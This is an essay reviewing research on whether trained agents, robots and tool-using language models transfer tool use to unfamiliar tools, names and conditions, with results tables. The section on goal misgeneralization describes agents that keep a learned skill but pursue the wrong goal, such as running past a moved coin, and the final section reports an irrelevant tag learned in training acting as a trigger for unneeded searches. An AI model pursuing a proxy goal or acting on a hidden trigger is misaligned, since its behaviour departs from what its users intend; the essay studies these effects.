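OpenLock players can assume that a lever is an object, but agents that learn from raw images may start without that knowledge. Shanahan, Crosby and colleagues point out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals* that psychologists can usually assume an animal sees objects, whereas an agent may succeed by using correlations between pixels.

*The Animal-AI Environment* offers 900 tests in a simulated arena, which the agent sees from ground level. The tests are divided into ten groups of 30 tasks, with three variants of each task. The food is a green ball, and the tools are blocks that the agent can push. In a version of the trap tube, pushing one block knocks the food into a red zone, and pushing the other does not. The attempt ends if the agent touches the red zone. In another task, the agent can pull the food out of the red zone only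 with a U-shaped block.

The researchers trained PPO and Dreamer-v3, an agent that learns to predict what will happen in its environment, for 25 million steps. They compared both with the environment's random and rule-following agents and with Trrrrr, the winner of an earlier competition. They also used existing data from 59 children aged six to ten, who had each played four tasks from every group.

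A statistical model in the paper gives the odds of passing for each player and each group of tasks. For Dreamer-v3 on tasks that need movable objects, the odds are 0.0483 × 6.54 × 0.367 ≈ 0.116, which is a pass rate of 0.116 / 1.116, or about 10 percent. The other pass rates in the table come from the same conversion. These estimates rely on the assumption that a harder group of tasks lowers every player's odds by the same factor, so they may differ from the raw scores.

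| Player | Food in an open arena | Earlier tasks in new colours | Tasks that need movable objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| PPO | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| Hand-written rules | 23% | 35% | 10% |
| Dreamer-v3 | 24% | 36% | 10% |
| Trrrrr | 52% | 65% | 28% |
| Children | 70% | 80% | 46% |

The middle column is the environment's "generalisation" group, in which walls, floors or ceilings have different colours. PPO and Dreamer-v3 trained on one variant of every task, including the recoloured ones, so a third of the test scenes were already familiar and the group did not test them on a held-out type of change. PPO still did no better than chance. It had learned a simple foraging task in the same arena when it trained on that alone, so it could see and steer. But it never mastered the wider set of tasks, so its low scores are weak evidence about transfer.

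Trrrrr's scores are better evidence because its developers had not seen the tests when they trained it. It outscored the other agents on tool tasks but did much worse than the children.

Dreamer-v3 did only about as well as the hand-written agent, which follows rules to head for food and turn when it gets stuck. The hand-written agent had an advantage because it received readings that identified the objects ahead, while Dreamer-v3 worked from pixels. Even so, the hand-written agent's score shows that an agent can pass many of the tests without knowing how tools work.

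The same problem arises in tests of object permanence, the knowledge that an object still exists when it is out of sight. If food rolls behind a wall and the agent does not fetch it, the agent may have lost track of the food, or it may be bad at getting around walls. An experimenter can check whether walls are the difficulty by making the wall transparent. If the agent does fetch the food, it may simply search behind every wall, which an experimenter can check by adding a wall with nothing behind it.

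*Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* compared PPO and Dreamer-v3 with children on three object-permanence tasks and a range of control tasks. The children did well on all of them. The agents' results were mixed and, overall, gave no evidence of robust object permanence in any agent. Tool tests need similar controls, because a single success on a hiding task could have suggested that an agent had object permanence. For instance, an agent that fails the virtual trap tube should also be tested on a version without a trap, to show whether it can move food with a block at all.

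### New colours in a survival game

Crafter is a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, fights off enemies and makes tools that let it gather harder materials. To collect a diamond, for example, it needs an iron pickaxe, which takes several simpler tools and resources to make. The game's score combines success rates on 22 achievements, from collecting wood to mining a diamond, and gives weight to rare ones.

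Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents*, made four versions of common objects such as trees, stones, cows and zombies that differed in colour but worked the same way. They varied how often agents met the last three versions in training, then tested the agents in worlds with only those three. The table gives average scores over ten runs for three of the six agents.

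| Share of each new version in training | PPO | PPO with memory | PPO with attention to parts of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.3 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| 1% | 7.3 | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| 4% | 9.1 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| 16% | 10.0 | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| No colour change at all | 10.3 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

All six agents scored between 28 and 46 percent lower than in training when the colours were completely new. Their scores did not drop when each new version had made up 16 percent of the objects in training.

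The agents could have recovered without learning to ignore colour, by learning separately that each of four kinds of tree gives wood. Testing them on trees of a fifth colour would check this. Similarly, PPO could have scored 7.3 with new colours without recognising any of the recoloured objects, since it could still earn points from water and other things that had not changed.

The agents with memory lost the most when the colours were new. In principle, they could have struck an unfamiliar tree, seen wood appear in the inventory and remembered the result. But standard training seldom teaches agents to explore this way, as Ghosh and colleagues argued.

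Stanić and colleagues designed the attention-based agents to treat a scene as a set of objects, hoping this would help with new colours. When the colours were entirely new, these agents scored 8.0 and the best standard agent without memory scored 7.7, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. The benefit was clearer when each new version made up 1 percent of the objects, with scores of 9.3 and 7.7.

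They also found that an agent without memory could carry out long sequences of steps because the inventory on the screen showed which tools it already had. Without this display, PPO scored 6.9 instead of 10.3.

*Inspecting Generalization of Reinforced Learners* (Ma, 2020) describes a related environment, a maze that the agent sees only as coloured digits. The colour stands for a direction and the digit for a distance, so a red 5 can mean that there is a wall five cells to the left. Agents with memory or attention coped well with new mazes when they chose one short move at a time, so they could evidently use the signs in new combinations. Each colour kept the same meaning, however, so the experiment did not test a change of labels. Ma uses "perceptual generalization" for coping with unfamiliar looks, whereas Wenke and colleagues use "perceptual" for changes of layout.

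### When an easier game is harder for the agent

Stanić and colleagues also changed the number of objects in Crafter. Agents that had trained with plentiful resources and few enemies scored between 15 and 18. In a world with few resources and many enemies, they scored between 3 and 5. The drop is weak evidence about transfer, because the second world is harder for any player.

Delfosse and colleagues avoided this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) by making Atari games simpler after agents had trained on them. Scores fell sharply in many of the simplified games, which the researchers attribute to the agents' use of shortcuts. Their earlier work on Pong, a simple tennis game, describes one such shortcut. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can play well by watching the paddle. If the opponent stops moving after it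 returns the ball, the game should be easier, but an agent that relies on the paddle misses shots it used to make.

To check that the changes had not made the games harder, the researchers also tested non-expert players. These players averaged 269 points in the original version of Bank Heist and 242 in a modified one. In Asterix, their average rose from 1,358 to 20,384. That increase overstates their improvement, because the average for random play also rose, from 219 to 2,063. Relative to random play, people's scores rose from about six times as high to about ten times as high.

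The human averages are too uncertain to show exactly how well people coped. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4,624 to 39,712 for the modified Asterix and from 72 to 470 for the modified Bank Heist, so a large loss is possible in Bank Heist. The players also started from a low level in some games, averaging 115 points in the original Amidar, compared with 7,128 for an expert. Beginners' scores have much less room to fall than those of an agent that has played a game millions of times. A fairer test would compare agents with people who had practised to a similar standard, and measure losses relative to starting scores.

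### A skill that serves the wrong goal

An agent whose score collapses may still play skilfully. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, often passing the coin on the way. They had kept the skill of crossing a level, but they used it to reach the place where the coin had been in training.

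Another of their games is closer to tool use. The agent needs keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening them. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was always worthwhile. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, agents kept collecting keys they could not use. They could still open chests with keys, but a test that counted only opened chests might suggest that they had forgotten how keys work.

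A lower score alone in a modified Atari game or a recoloured Crafter world does not show whether the agent no longer recognises an object, cannot use it, or is pursuing something else. Researchers can separate these explanations by recording what the agent approaches, what it does there and whether it succeeds. In a tool task, they could also place the tool next to the target. If the agent then uses the tool correctly, it probably failed originally at finding or choosing it.

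### What people bring to a game

People start these games already knowing that doors open, walls block the way and fire is dangerous. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps. They changed the look of a simple platform game but kept its underlying rules and goal. Some versions replaced familiar pictures with meaningless ones, so that players could no longer recognise a ladder or a key. People took about two minutes to finish the original and more than 20 to finish the most heavily disguised version.

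These players were learning each version for the first time, so the experiment does not measure transfer after training. It does show that people rely heavily on familiar appearances, though they can cope with a change of colour. A person who meets a purple tree in Crafter can still recognise it by its shape, after years of seeing trees. An agent that has seen only one kind of tree has no basis for treating shape as more important than colour.

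The comparisons with people in OpenLock, the Animal-AI arena and Atari therefore test a person with a lifetime of experience against an agent with experience of one game, so they measure more than the ability to learn from the game itself. They are useful to anyone who wants agents to do what people can do. To find out whether people or agents learn causes more readily, an experimenter should give both an equally unfamiliar world, with meaningless shapes in place of levers and trees. Prior experience is less likely to explain the students' advantage from matching structures in OpenLock, because both groups of students knew the same amount about doors.

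### Agents that can experiment first

Agents in most of these tests earn or lose points from their first move. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) let language models investigate first. They built INTERPHYRE, a set of two-dimensional physics puzzles in which a model can inspect a scene, change it and run simulations. Each level is a type of puzzle with many randomly generated examples. In the catapult level, the height of a drop largely determines how far something flies.

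Their method, HExA, adds a way to learn from one puzzle to the next. After a batch of puzzles, a language model compares the successful and failed attempts and writes short notes on what worked and what went wrong. The most useful notes go into the prompt for the next batch, but the network does not change. The researchers then freeze the notes and test the model on puzzles held out from the same level.

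Without this method, the models solved almost none of the puzzles on the two hardest levels. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 83 percent on one level and 96 percent on the other, while GPT-6 Astra solved 100 and 76 percent.

Chandra and colleagues also held out a whole level, the catapult, so none of the model's notes came from catapult puzzles. Notes from easier levels still raised success on the catapult from 11 to 44 percent. The comparison model could also run experiments, so the gain came from the notes and not just from the chance to experiment. The researchers call this zero-shot transfer, but the model could still test its ideas on each catapult before it succeeded.

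The transferred knowledge may have been a better way to search. One note from the catapult level gives a recommended starting height of −0.5 and the distance that each quarter-unit change adds or removes, which applies only to that machine. Another note's advice is to stop moving in small steps when a small change has a large effect, and to keep halving the range of possible values instead. This could help with many puzzles, regardless of the model's knowledge of their physics. The scoring also rewards persistent search, because an attempt counts as a success as soon as one simulation works.

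These results, together with Gemini's performance in OpenLock, show that some artificial agents can use what they learned in one situation to solve a new one with different details. They do not contradict the earlier failures, which involved small networks that learned a single game from scratch. A language model was trained on text about levers, catapults and methods of search, so it resembles Dubey and colleagues' players more than it resembles an agent in Crafter. The tests also differ, because INTERPHYRE measures whether a model can find a solution when it may experiment, while the Crafter and Atari tests measure whether a trained policy still works when the game changes.

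A conflict test in INTERPHYRE could address the two questions together. An experimenter could keep the catapult's appearance but change its physics so that a lower drop sends the object less far, then compare models with and without the catapult notes. The notes would probably mislead the model that has them at first. If that model saw the object fall short in a simulation and raised the drop, it would be using evidence about what the catapult now does, but if it kept returning to −0.5, it would be following a recipe tied to the catapult's appearance.

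## Robots and physical tools

Changing a physical tool's appearance can also change its causal role, because a tool's shape largely determines its function. Replacing a hammer with a shoe, for example, changes not only how the tool looks but also its weight, where to hold it and how to swing it. In a gridworld, by contrast, a programmer can change a trap's colour without affecting what it does.

### A hook and its replacements

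Suppose a robot arm has learned to fetch a ball with a hook. The ball has a radius of 3 cm. The hook has a long shaft, 2 cm thick, and a crossbar at the far end that extends 10 cm to the left from the middle of the shaft. The robot lays the shaft 5 cm to the right of the ball's centre, with the crossbar beyond the ball, and pulls.

The crossbar has to reach past the ball's centre, or its tip will tend to push the ball aside. The middle of the shaft can't get closer to the ball's centre than the ball's radius r plus half the shaft's thickness t. The crossbar's length c must therefore satisfy

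c > r + t/2 = 3 + 1 = 4 cm

| Replacement for the hook | Can it pull the ball? | Does the old motion work? |
|---|---|---|
| The same hook, painted red | Yes | Yes |
| A T-shaped bar that extends 10 cm to each side | Yes | Yes |
| A mirror-image hook | Yes | No, the shaft has to go to the left of the ball |
| A book, if the arm can reach over the ball | Yes | No, the robot has to lower the book behind the ball |
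| The same hook with a 3 cm crossbar | No | No |

A robot can pass with the red hook or the T-shaped bar by repeating the motion it already learned, so success with either is weak evidence that it has learned why hooks work. Some earlier studies used even easier tests. *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* notes that their tools look similar and arguably belong to one category.

The hook with the short crossbar looks much like the original but cannot pull this ball. It could still pull a ball with a radius of 1 cm, because whether a tool works depends on the target as well as the tool. A robot that has learned this relationship between tool and target should move the mirror-image hook to the other side of the ball and reject the hook with the short crossbar, whereas one that goes by overall resemblance should use both as it used the original.

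A robot that fails with the mirror-image hook may not have learned that the crossbar belongs behind the ball, or it may have learned this but let the hook slip. Similarly, some apes could steer food past traps with their fingers but not with a stick. Recording where the robot places the hook before it pulls would help to separate errors in choosing from errors in handling. *GROW²* (2026) treats choosing which object to use as the tool and choosing which region of it to use as separate steps.

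### Handling without choosing

In *SimToolReal*, Kedia, Lum and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a policy for a robot arm with a five-fingered hand. In simulation, they generated random objects, each with a handle and a head made of blocks and cylinders, and rewarded the policy for grasping them and moving them into random poses. They then ran the policy on a real robot, using 12 tools it had never handled, including hammers, brushes and screwdrivers. The policy worked well with most of them without further training.

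The general policy was compared with six specialist policies, each trained by reinforcement learning in simulation on one tool and one path through the air. It matched the specialists on their own tools and paths. The specialists did much worse on a new path, and worse still with a new tool of the same type, such as a blue brush in place of a red one. The two brushes also differ in shape, so this result does not show that the specialists relied on colour.

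The general policy did not need to learn what any tool was for. A video of a person supplied the path, and the score was the share of positions along it that the tool reached, whether or not a nail went in. The policy received the tool's pose and a box around the part to grasp, but no description of the head. In 44 percent of failures the system lost track of the tool's pose, and in 35 percent the hand dropped the tool. These tracking and grip failures could also occur with a policy that had learned what a hammer is for.

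### Reinforcement against imitation

The clearest comparison of training methods comes from a task without tools. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. The simulated robot had to put a named object on a plate.

One version of the model learned by imitating 16,000 demonstrations from a motion-planning program, and adding more demonstrations did not improve it. The other started with 140 demonstrations and then trained with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. It earned a small reward for holding the right object and a larger one for placing it. Training varied the table, the object and the positions for both versions. The tests used new tables, objects and positions, and added some types of change that were absent from training.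 The last two columns of the results table show each success rate divided by the same policy's rate in familiar conditions.

| What was new | Success, imitation | Success, reinforcement | Share kept, imitation | Share kept, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.1% | 93.8% | – | – |
| Table surface | 71.9% | 84.4% | 92% | 90% |
| Strong visual noise | 50.5% | 66.7% | 65% | 71% |
| Object to pick up | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58% | 76% |
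| Plate or other receptacle | 61.5% | 75.0% | 79% | 80% |
| Wording of the instruction | 67.2% | 89.1% | 86% | 95% |
| Positions of object and plate | 56.8% | 80.7% | 73% | 86% |
| Robot's starting pose | 33.9% | 79.7% | 43% | 85% |
| Object moved during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% | 37% | 79% |

Reinforcement learning scored highest in every condition, but it already led by 16 points when nothing was new. After accounting for that lead, it had no advantage with new tables or receptacles, a moderate one with new objects, and a very large one when the robot started in an unfamiliar pose or the object moved.

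With new objects, most of the difference between the policies arose after the robot had picked the object up, which suggests that better recognition was not the main cause. The imitation policy grasped the new object in 82 percent of attempts and the reinforcement policy in 88 percent, but this 6-point gap had grown to 26 points by the end of the task. In one recorded attempt, the imitation policy kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding. When the robot had to choose between two new objects, the imitation policy grasped the right one in 66 percent of attempts but completed the task in only 30 percent. The reinforcement policy grasped the right one in 75 percent and completed the task in 58 percent.

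Liu and colleagues suggest that a policy learns to recover from awkward situations through trial and error, while the planner's demonstrations contain few mistakes to recover from. Demonstrations by people, which include slips and corrections, might therefore narrow the gap.

Their tests do not include a familiar-looking object with a new function. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test by separating changes that leave the learned action valid from changes that call for a different one. They tested two newer VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, after training by imitation. Both did much better when the learned action still worked, such as after a change in wording or appearance, than when objects swapped places or the goal changed.

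π0.5 carried out a behaviour from its training in 69 percent of 381 attempts on specially altered tasks, and its movements became incoherent in only 4 percent. Nine of the attempts distinguished choosing an object from handling it particularly clearly. In these, the researchers swapped two objects and also shifted them. Each time, the robot correctly adjusted its reach to the shift but went for the wrong object, the one that now stood in the named object's old place.

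The training data was largely the cause, because each instruction nearly always went with the same narrow set of movements. Chen and colleagues added demonstrations in which one instruction required different actions in visibly different scenes, and trained on matching pairs together. On a real robot arm, successes with objects in new positions rose from 3 to 35 out of 40, with the same number of demonstrations. Imitation can therefore teach a robot to use the scene if the instruction alone is not enough to choose the action.

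### Old functions, new tools

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FuncBridge*, tested a simulated robot arm with unfamiliar tools. The arm had to hit a cube, sweep a cylinder or hook a ball towards itself. All the policies learned by imitating demonstrations with a hammer, a T-shaped object, a pickaxe and a mustard bottle, and were then tested with a scoop, a shoe and a book.

FuncBridge splits the problem between two networks. The first learns from videos without robot commands. It predicts how seven points will move: one on the part of the tool that should make contact, one on the target and five spread over the tool. The second network turns these paths into arm movements. A hammer head and the heel of a shoe can approach a target along similar paths even though the arm has to move differently. The test tools were new to the second network, but the paper describes them as held out from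 "action-labeled training", so the first network may have seen them in videos.

Two of the comparison methods, flow matching and diffusion policy, map images directly to actions. The third, ATM, also predicts the paths of points, but it learned this from general robot tasks. Each number in the table is an average over 270 attempts.

| Function | FuncBridge | Flow matching | Diffusion policy | ATM |
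|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting | 36% | 9% | 17% | 8% |
| Sweeping | 45% | 30% | 27% | 25% |
| Hooking | 23% | 14% | 9% | 14% |

FuncBridge had the highest average success rate for every function but still failed in most attempts. When hooking with a book, which resembles the earlier example, it succeeded 24 percent of the time, no better than ATM.

These scores mainly measure handling, because the experimenters marked the part of the tool that had to make contact. In further experiments on hitting, the second network succeeded in 49 percent of attempts when given both the contact points and the correct paths. Success fell to 36 percent with predicted paths, and to 31 percent when GPT-6 Astra, with no training for the task, also chose the contact points.

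Success at hitting rose from 16 percent after demonstrations with one tool to 36 percent with four, but only to 39 percent with seven. *A²-VLA* (2026), which adapts robot policies to new tools by looking for parts with similar functions, also found that starting with more tools generally improved success on unseen ones.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that FuncBridge has trouble with new tools that need substantially different motions. Such tools would provide the best evidence of whether a robot has learned why a tool such as a hook works or only a family of similar paths, because only the first kind of knowledge could help it find a new motion.

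### Tool tasks by training method

*KinDER* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares more methods on a set of simulated robot tasks, several of which involve tools. Three of the tool tasks are pressing a button, with a stick if the button is out of reach; pulling an object out from among obstacles with a hook; and moving small objects into a closed drawer, with an optional sweeper. The table gives success rates for six of the 13 methods.

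| Method | Training for the task | Button | Hook | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with hand-built skills | None | 99% | 1% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 with the same skills | None | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion policy | Imitation | 10% | 0% | 14% |
| π0.5 | Imitation, after general robot training | 53% | 43% | 0% |
| PPO | Reinforcement | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| SAC (soft actor-critic) | Reinforcement | 0% | 0% | 0% |

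Reinforcement learning did badly in KinDER, unlike in Liu and colleagues' study, where PPO improved a large model that had already seen many robot demonstrations. KinDER's agents started untrained and lost one point per step until they succeeded. As in the 2019 trap tube, they had little to learn from until they succeeded by chance. Rewards for partial progress helped somewhat, but success rates stayed low.

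PPO may not have used the stick even in the 14 percent of button-task attempts that succeeded. Those attempts took about 17 steps on average, compared with about 53 for the planner, which solved nearly every version. PPO probably succeeded mainly when the button was close enough to press directly. Separate scores for buttons within and beyond reach would show whether this is true.

In the drawer task, the policies failed at different stages, which the final scores alone don't show. The diffusion policy opened the drawer in 87 percent of attempts, grasped the sweeper in 74 percent, swept at least some objects in 22 percent and finished in 14 percent. Most of its failures came after it had grasped the sweeper. π0.5 opened the drawer in only 1 percent of attempts, so we can't tell from its final score of zero whether it could use a sweeper.

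### Damaged and missing tools

Questions about pictures can test tool choice without requiring a model to handle objects. *PhysToolBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed 32 models a task and a picture of numbered objects, and asked which of them the task required. The models could answer "none". They had no training for the test, and five people took it for comparison.

In the easy questions, the picture includes the usual tool for the task. In another set, that tool is present but may be useless, as with a cracked plunger. The hardest questions require a substitute, such as a coin to turn a flat-head screw.

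| Who answered | Usual tool works | Usual tool is damaged | Substitute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (lowest and highest) | 92–96% | 90–94% | 82–89% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 37% | 46% |
| o3 | 93% | 23% | 50% |
| Grok-4 | 74% | 52% | 40% |
| Prismatic-7B | 7% | 56% | 1% |

The damaged tools are a conflict test, because the object's identity suggests one answer and its condition another. GPT-5 and o3 usually chose correctly when the tool worked, but did worse with damaged tools than with substitutes. Prismatic-7B, a small model that OpenVLA is built on, got the highest score on damaged tools, but only because it tended to answer "None" to everything. A fairer test would pair each damaged tool with an intact one in the same scene and give credit only for getting both right. A model that always chose the tool or always answered "None" would then score zero.

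Some of the errors came from missed visual details. When Zhang and colleagues used a program to crop out each object for a second inspection, GPT-5's score on damaged tools rose from 37 to 55 percent. A model may fail to detect a crack in a plunger even if it can state that a cracked plunger cannot hold suction.

These models date from 2025 or earlier. In *Beyond APIs*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested some newer ones, again without training them for the task, on PhysTool-Bench, a different benchmark with a similar name. A model had to pick all the necessary tools from a cluttered picture and put them in the right order. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 21 percent of cases and GPT-5.2 in 11 percent. A human annotator reached 38 percent overall and 75 percent on familiar kinds of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had an advantage, because the researchers had also used it to check the answer key.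 In 42 to 61 percent of errors, the model replaced the right tool with one that had a similar function, so the models often identified roughly what the job required.

A model may choose the right action while making little use of the object in the picture. In *GroundBench*, Sattigeri (2026) asked three OpenAI models, without task training, what action a part of an object called for. When the models were given the part's location but not its name, none beat the 53 percent that comes from always giving the most common answer. They did better only when the part's name was enough to determine the action, and on those questions GPT-5 did just as well without the picture. GPT-4o mini did worse on one set without the picture, so at least one model made some use of it. A model that relies on the name alone would choose the same action for a cracked plunger as for an intact one.

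## Language-model agents and software tools

A programmer can rename a software tool in one line without changing what it does. Label and function are harder to separate in the 2019 grid and in most physical tools, so software tools allow a better test of which one an agent relies on. They also create a new difficulty, because the agents are language models, which have been trained on a great deal of text about tools before they learn to use one.

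### How a language model calls a tool

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. To give it a tool, a developer adds an entry to the text that the model reads before the user's question. The entry contains the tool's name, a description in ordinary English, and a list of its inputs, called arguments. To call the tool, the model writes the name and a value for each argument in a set format. A separate program detects the call, pauses the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then writes either another call or its answer.

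Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in their work on OpenAgent, their name for tool use in conditions that differ from training. A user supplies a phone number and asks for the location of the place it belongs to. No tool converts a phone number directly into a location, so the model calls `caller_id_lookup` with the number to get the place's name, then calls `search_map_coordinates` with that name and answers with the longitude and latitude it returns.

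Developers teach models to call tools in two main ways. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce worked examples of correct calls. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the questions itself and receives a reward. Lv and colleagues gave 0.8 for a correct answer and up to 0.2 for correct formatting. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model attempts each question several times. The algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average and trains the model to make the text of above-average attempts more likely.

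As in the trap tube, the reward does not depend on why the agent chose a tool. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) point out that as long as the list of tools stays the same, a policy that reads the descriptions makes the same calls as one that relies on a familiar name or a position in the list.

Like the pebbles in the toy tube, a tool's description lets an agent know what the tool does before using it, but the description can be wrong. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tested a model called Hunyuan-3-High on altered tools and found that false descriptions, such as a claim that a file reader could open only certain types of file, lowered success more than any other edit. Adding a fake tool or removing a real one lowered it by only about five points. A misdescribed tool still runs without an error message, so the model gets no warning. An experimenter can therefore separately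 vary a tool's name, its description, and what it does when the model calls it.

### New names for old tools

Lv and colleagues trained one copy of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with supervised training and another with reinforcement learning. The models used twelve tools to look up places in Beijing, distances and ticket prices. To prevent the models from answering from memory, the researchers replaced real place names and phone numbers with random strings and used different places for training and testing. The tools never varied in training, so every change in the table is of a type the models had not seen in training.

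| What changed in the test | Before training | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Tool renamed with synonyms | 27.2% | 78.5% | 90.3% |
| Small word or number added to the name | 29.3% | 76.7% | 90.6% |
| Random identifier as the name | 22.4% | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| Familiar name, but the description forbids its old use | 20.8% | 49.8% | 68.7% |
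| Price multiplier changed from 0.5 to 0.1 | 28.0% | 68.9% | 92.3% |
| All tools and questions moved to a medical setting | 26.8% | 59.2% | 87.8% |
| Dependencies between tools reversed | 20.2% | 39.7% | 43.6% |

For the first four kinds of change, the researchers altered one of three tools at a time, and the table gives the average of the three scores. All scores cover the full set of 880 test questions, including many that don't need the altered tool, so they understate how much performance drops on the questions that do.

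The renaming changed only the tools' labels, and their descriptions stayed accurate. For example, `get_adult_cost_by_name` became `fetch_grownup_price_using_name` with synonyms and `Tool_r6t7` with a random identifier. The reinforcement-learning agent lost about 1 point with synonyms and 5 with random identifiers, compared with 4 and 17 for the supervised agent. Changing the price tool's name only slightly, to `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, lowered the supervised agent's accuracy to 66.9 percent and raised its share of invalid calls from about 0.5 to 17 percent.

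The forbidden tools test whether a model relies on a tool's name or its description, because the two lead to opposite choices. In one version, `search_map_coordinates` kept its name but was now described as returning only the location of the Eiffel Tower, while a tool with an unfamiliar name took over its old function. Lv and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model attend to what descriptions mean, while supervised training leaves it dependent on names.

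The detailed scores support a weaker conclusion. The reinforcement-learning agent's accuracy fell to 68.2 percent when the researchers forbade the old distance tool, and to 69.2 percent in a separate test where that tool returned nothing. Both tests listed a working substitute. The agent therefore did no better with a clear warning in the description than when the tool failed without warning.

With the coordinates tool, the agent did heed the warning and almost never called the forbidden tool (the recorded rate is 0.14 percent). But its accuracy was only 73.5 percent, compared with 91.7 percent when only the tool's name had changed. It also made fewer calls per question, so it may often have answered without looking up the location. Avoiding the wrong tool seems to be a separate skill from finding the right one.

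Reliance on names also grew during reinforcement learning. After 40 training steps, the agent kept 89 percent of its ordinary accuracy when a familiar tool became forbidden, and after 280 steps it kept 75 percent. Its advantage over the supervised agent may come less from trial and error than from smaller changes to its network. Supervised training used a learning rate 30 times as high and ran for 800 steps, so it probably changed the network much more.

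Other agents trained with reinforcement learning have been less robust. Tajdini and colleagues found that new kinds of change to the tool list cut such an agent's accuracy by nearly 25 percent. They argue that training on many versions of the list only widens the range of versions an agent can handle, because the agent is not rewarded for treating equivalent lists alike. To address this, they replace every name with a neutral identifier, then show the model two versions of the same list and penalise it for favouring a tool in one version more than its equivalent in the other. This recovered 10.5 percent.

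### A new rule and a new order

One test changed what a familiar tool did. The price tool returned a discounted price, and its description gave the multiplier used to calculate it. Some questions asked for the original price, so the agent had to divide by the multiplier. The multiplier was always 0.5 in training. When it was changed to 0.1, the reinforcement-learning agent did as well as before, while the supervised agent's score fell by 13 points.

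In one error, the supervised agent received 18.8 from the tool, noted the new multiplier and wrote out 18.8 / 0.1, but gave the result as 94, with the correct 188 in brackets. Dividing by 0.2, the multiplier for child tickets in training, gives 94. Lv and colleagues attribute the mistake to the old multiplier of 0.5, but that would have given 37.6. To pass this test, a model only has to copy a number from the description into a calculation, which is useful but does not take much understanding of the tool.

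Reversing the dependencies hurt both agents much more. In training, a place's name led to its coordinates, the coordinates to its phone number, and the phone number back to its name. The test reversed these links, so finding a phone number from a name took one call instead of two, and finding coordinates from a name took two instead of one. The descriptions gave the new inputs and outputs, yet both trained agents lost more than half their accuracy. Lv and colleagues found that the agents often acted as if the old links still existed.

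Unfamiliar tools cannot explain this result, because the reinforcement-learning agent still scored 87.8 percent on the medical version, which changed the names of all twelve tools and the subject of the questions but kept the links. The agent seems to have learned an order of calls that it could reuse on medical questions, but not how to work out a new order from new descriptions. When the links were reversed, the two trained agents kept only 48 percent of their accuracy, while the untrained model kept 69 percent of its initially low accuracy.

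The small difference between the trained agents in this test is not reliable, because stopping the supervised agent's training slightly earlier would have made reinforcement learning look far better. The supervised agent scored 15.1 percent after 600 training steps and 39.7 percent after 800, although its ordinary accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

Lv and colleagues reduced the supervised agent's losses by mixing altered examples into its training. The relative loss from forbidden tools fell from 50 to 4 percent. They also report an improvement for reversed dependencies, but the scores they list for the original agent match those from the medical version, so it is unclear whether they measured this improvement on reversed dependencies. They also replaced the simulated distance tool with a live route-planning service, retrained both agents, and found similar results for the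 changes they repeated.

### A tag that triggers a search

Yang and colleagues added an irrelevant tag to the questions rather than altering the tools, as OpenAgent did. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 500 factual questions, for which a web search helps, and 500 maths problems, for which running Python code helps. In each training run, they attached one tag to every question of one type. One tag was a label that looked like a reference to a web index, another was the word "[REFERENCE]", and a third was an instruction about how to format the answer.

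The test uses each maths problem twice, once with the tag and once without. The measure is the difference in how often the agent searches:

Δ = P(search | problem with tag) − P(search | problem without tag)

Everything else about the problem is the same, so a difference larger than chance must come from the tag. The table shows results for agents that saw the tag on factual questions in training. The harder problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and the school problems came from a collection the researchers kept out of training.

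| Tag | Harder maths problems | School maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6 − 2.7 = 19.9 points | 40.1 − 0.9 = 39.2 points |
| Answer-format instruction | 23.4 − 1.7 = 21.7 points | 9.5 − 0.0 = 9.5 points |
| "[REFERENCE]" | 9.5 − 1.8 = 7.7 points | 21.3 − 1.2 = 20.1 points |

Two comparisons link the effect to training with the tags. The tags changed the untrained model's search rate by at most 0.4 points. They raised the search rate of agents trained on the same questions without tags by at most 1.8 points.

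Yang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment and found little effect. They attached tags that suggested programming, such as "[CODE]", to the maths problems in training, then tested whether those tags made agents run Python on factual questions. The largest increase was 5.2 points, and the same tag produced an increase of 4.1 points in agents that had never trained with it.

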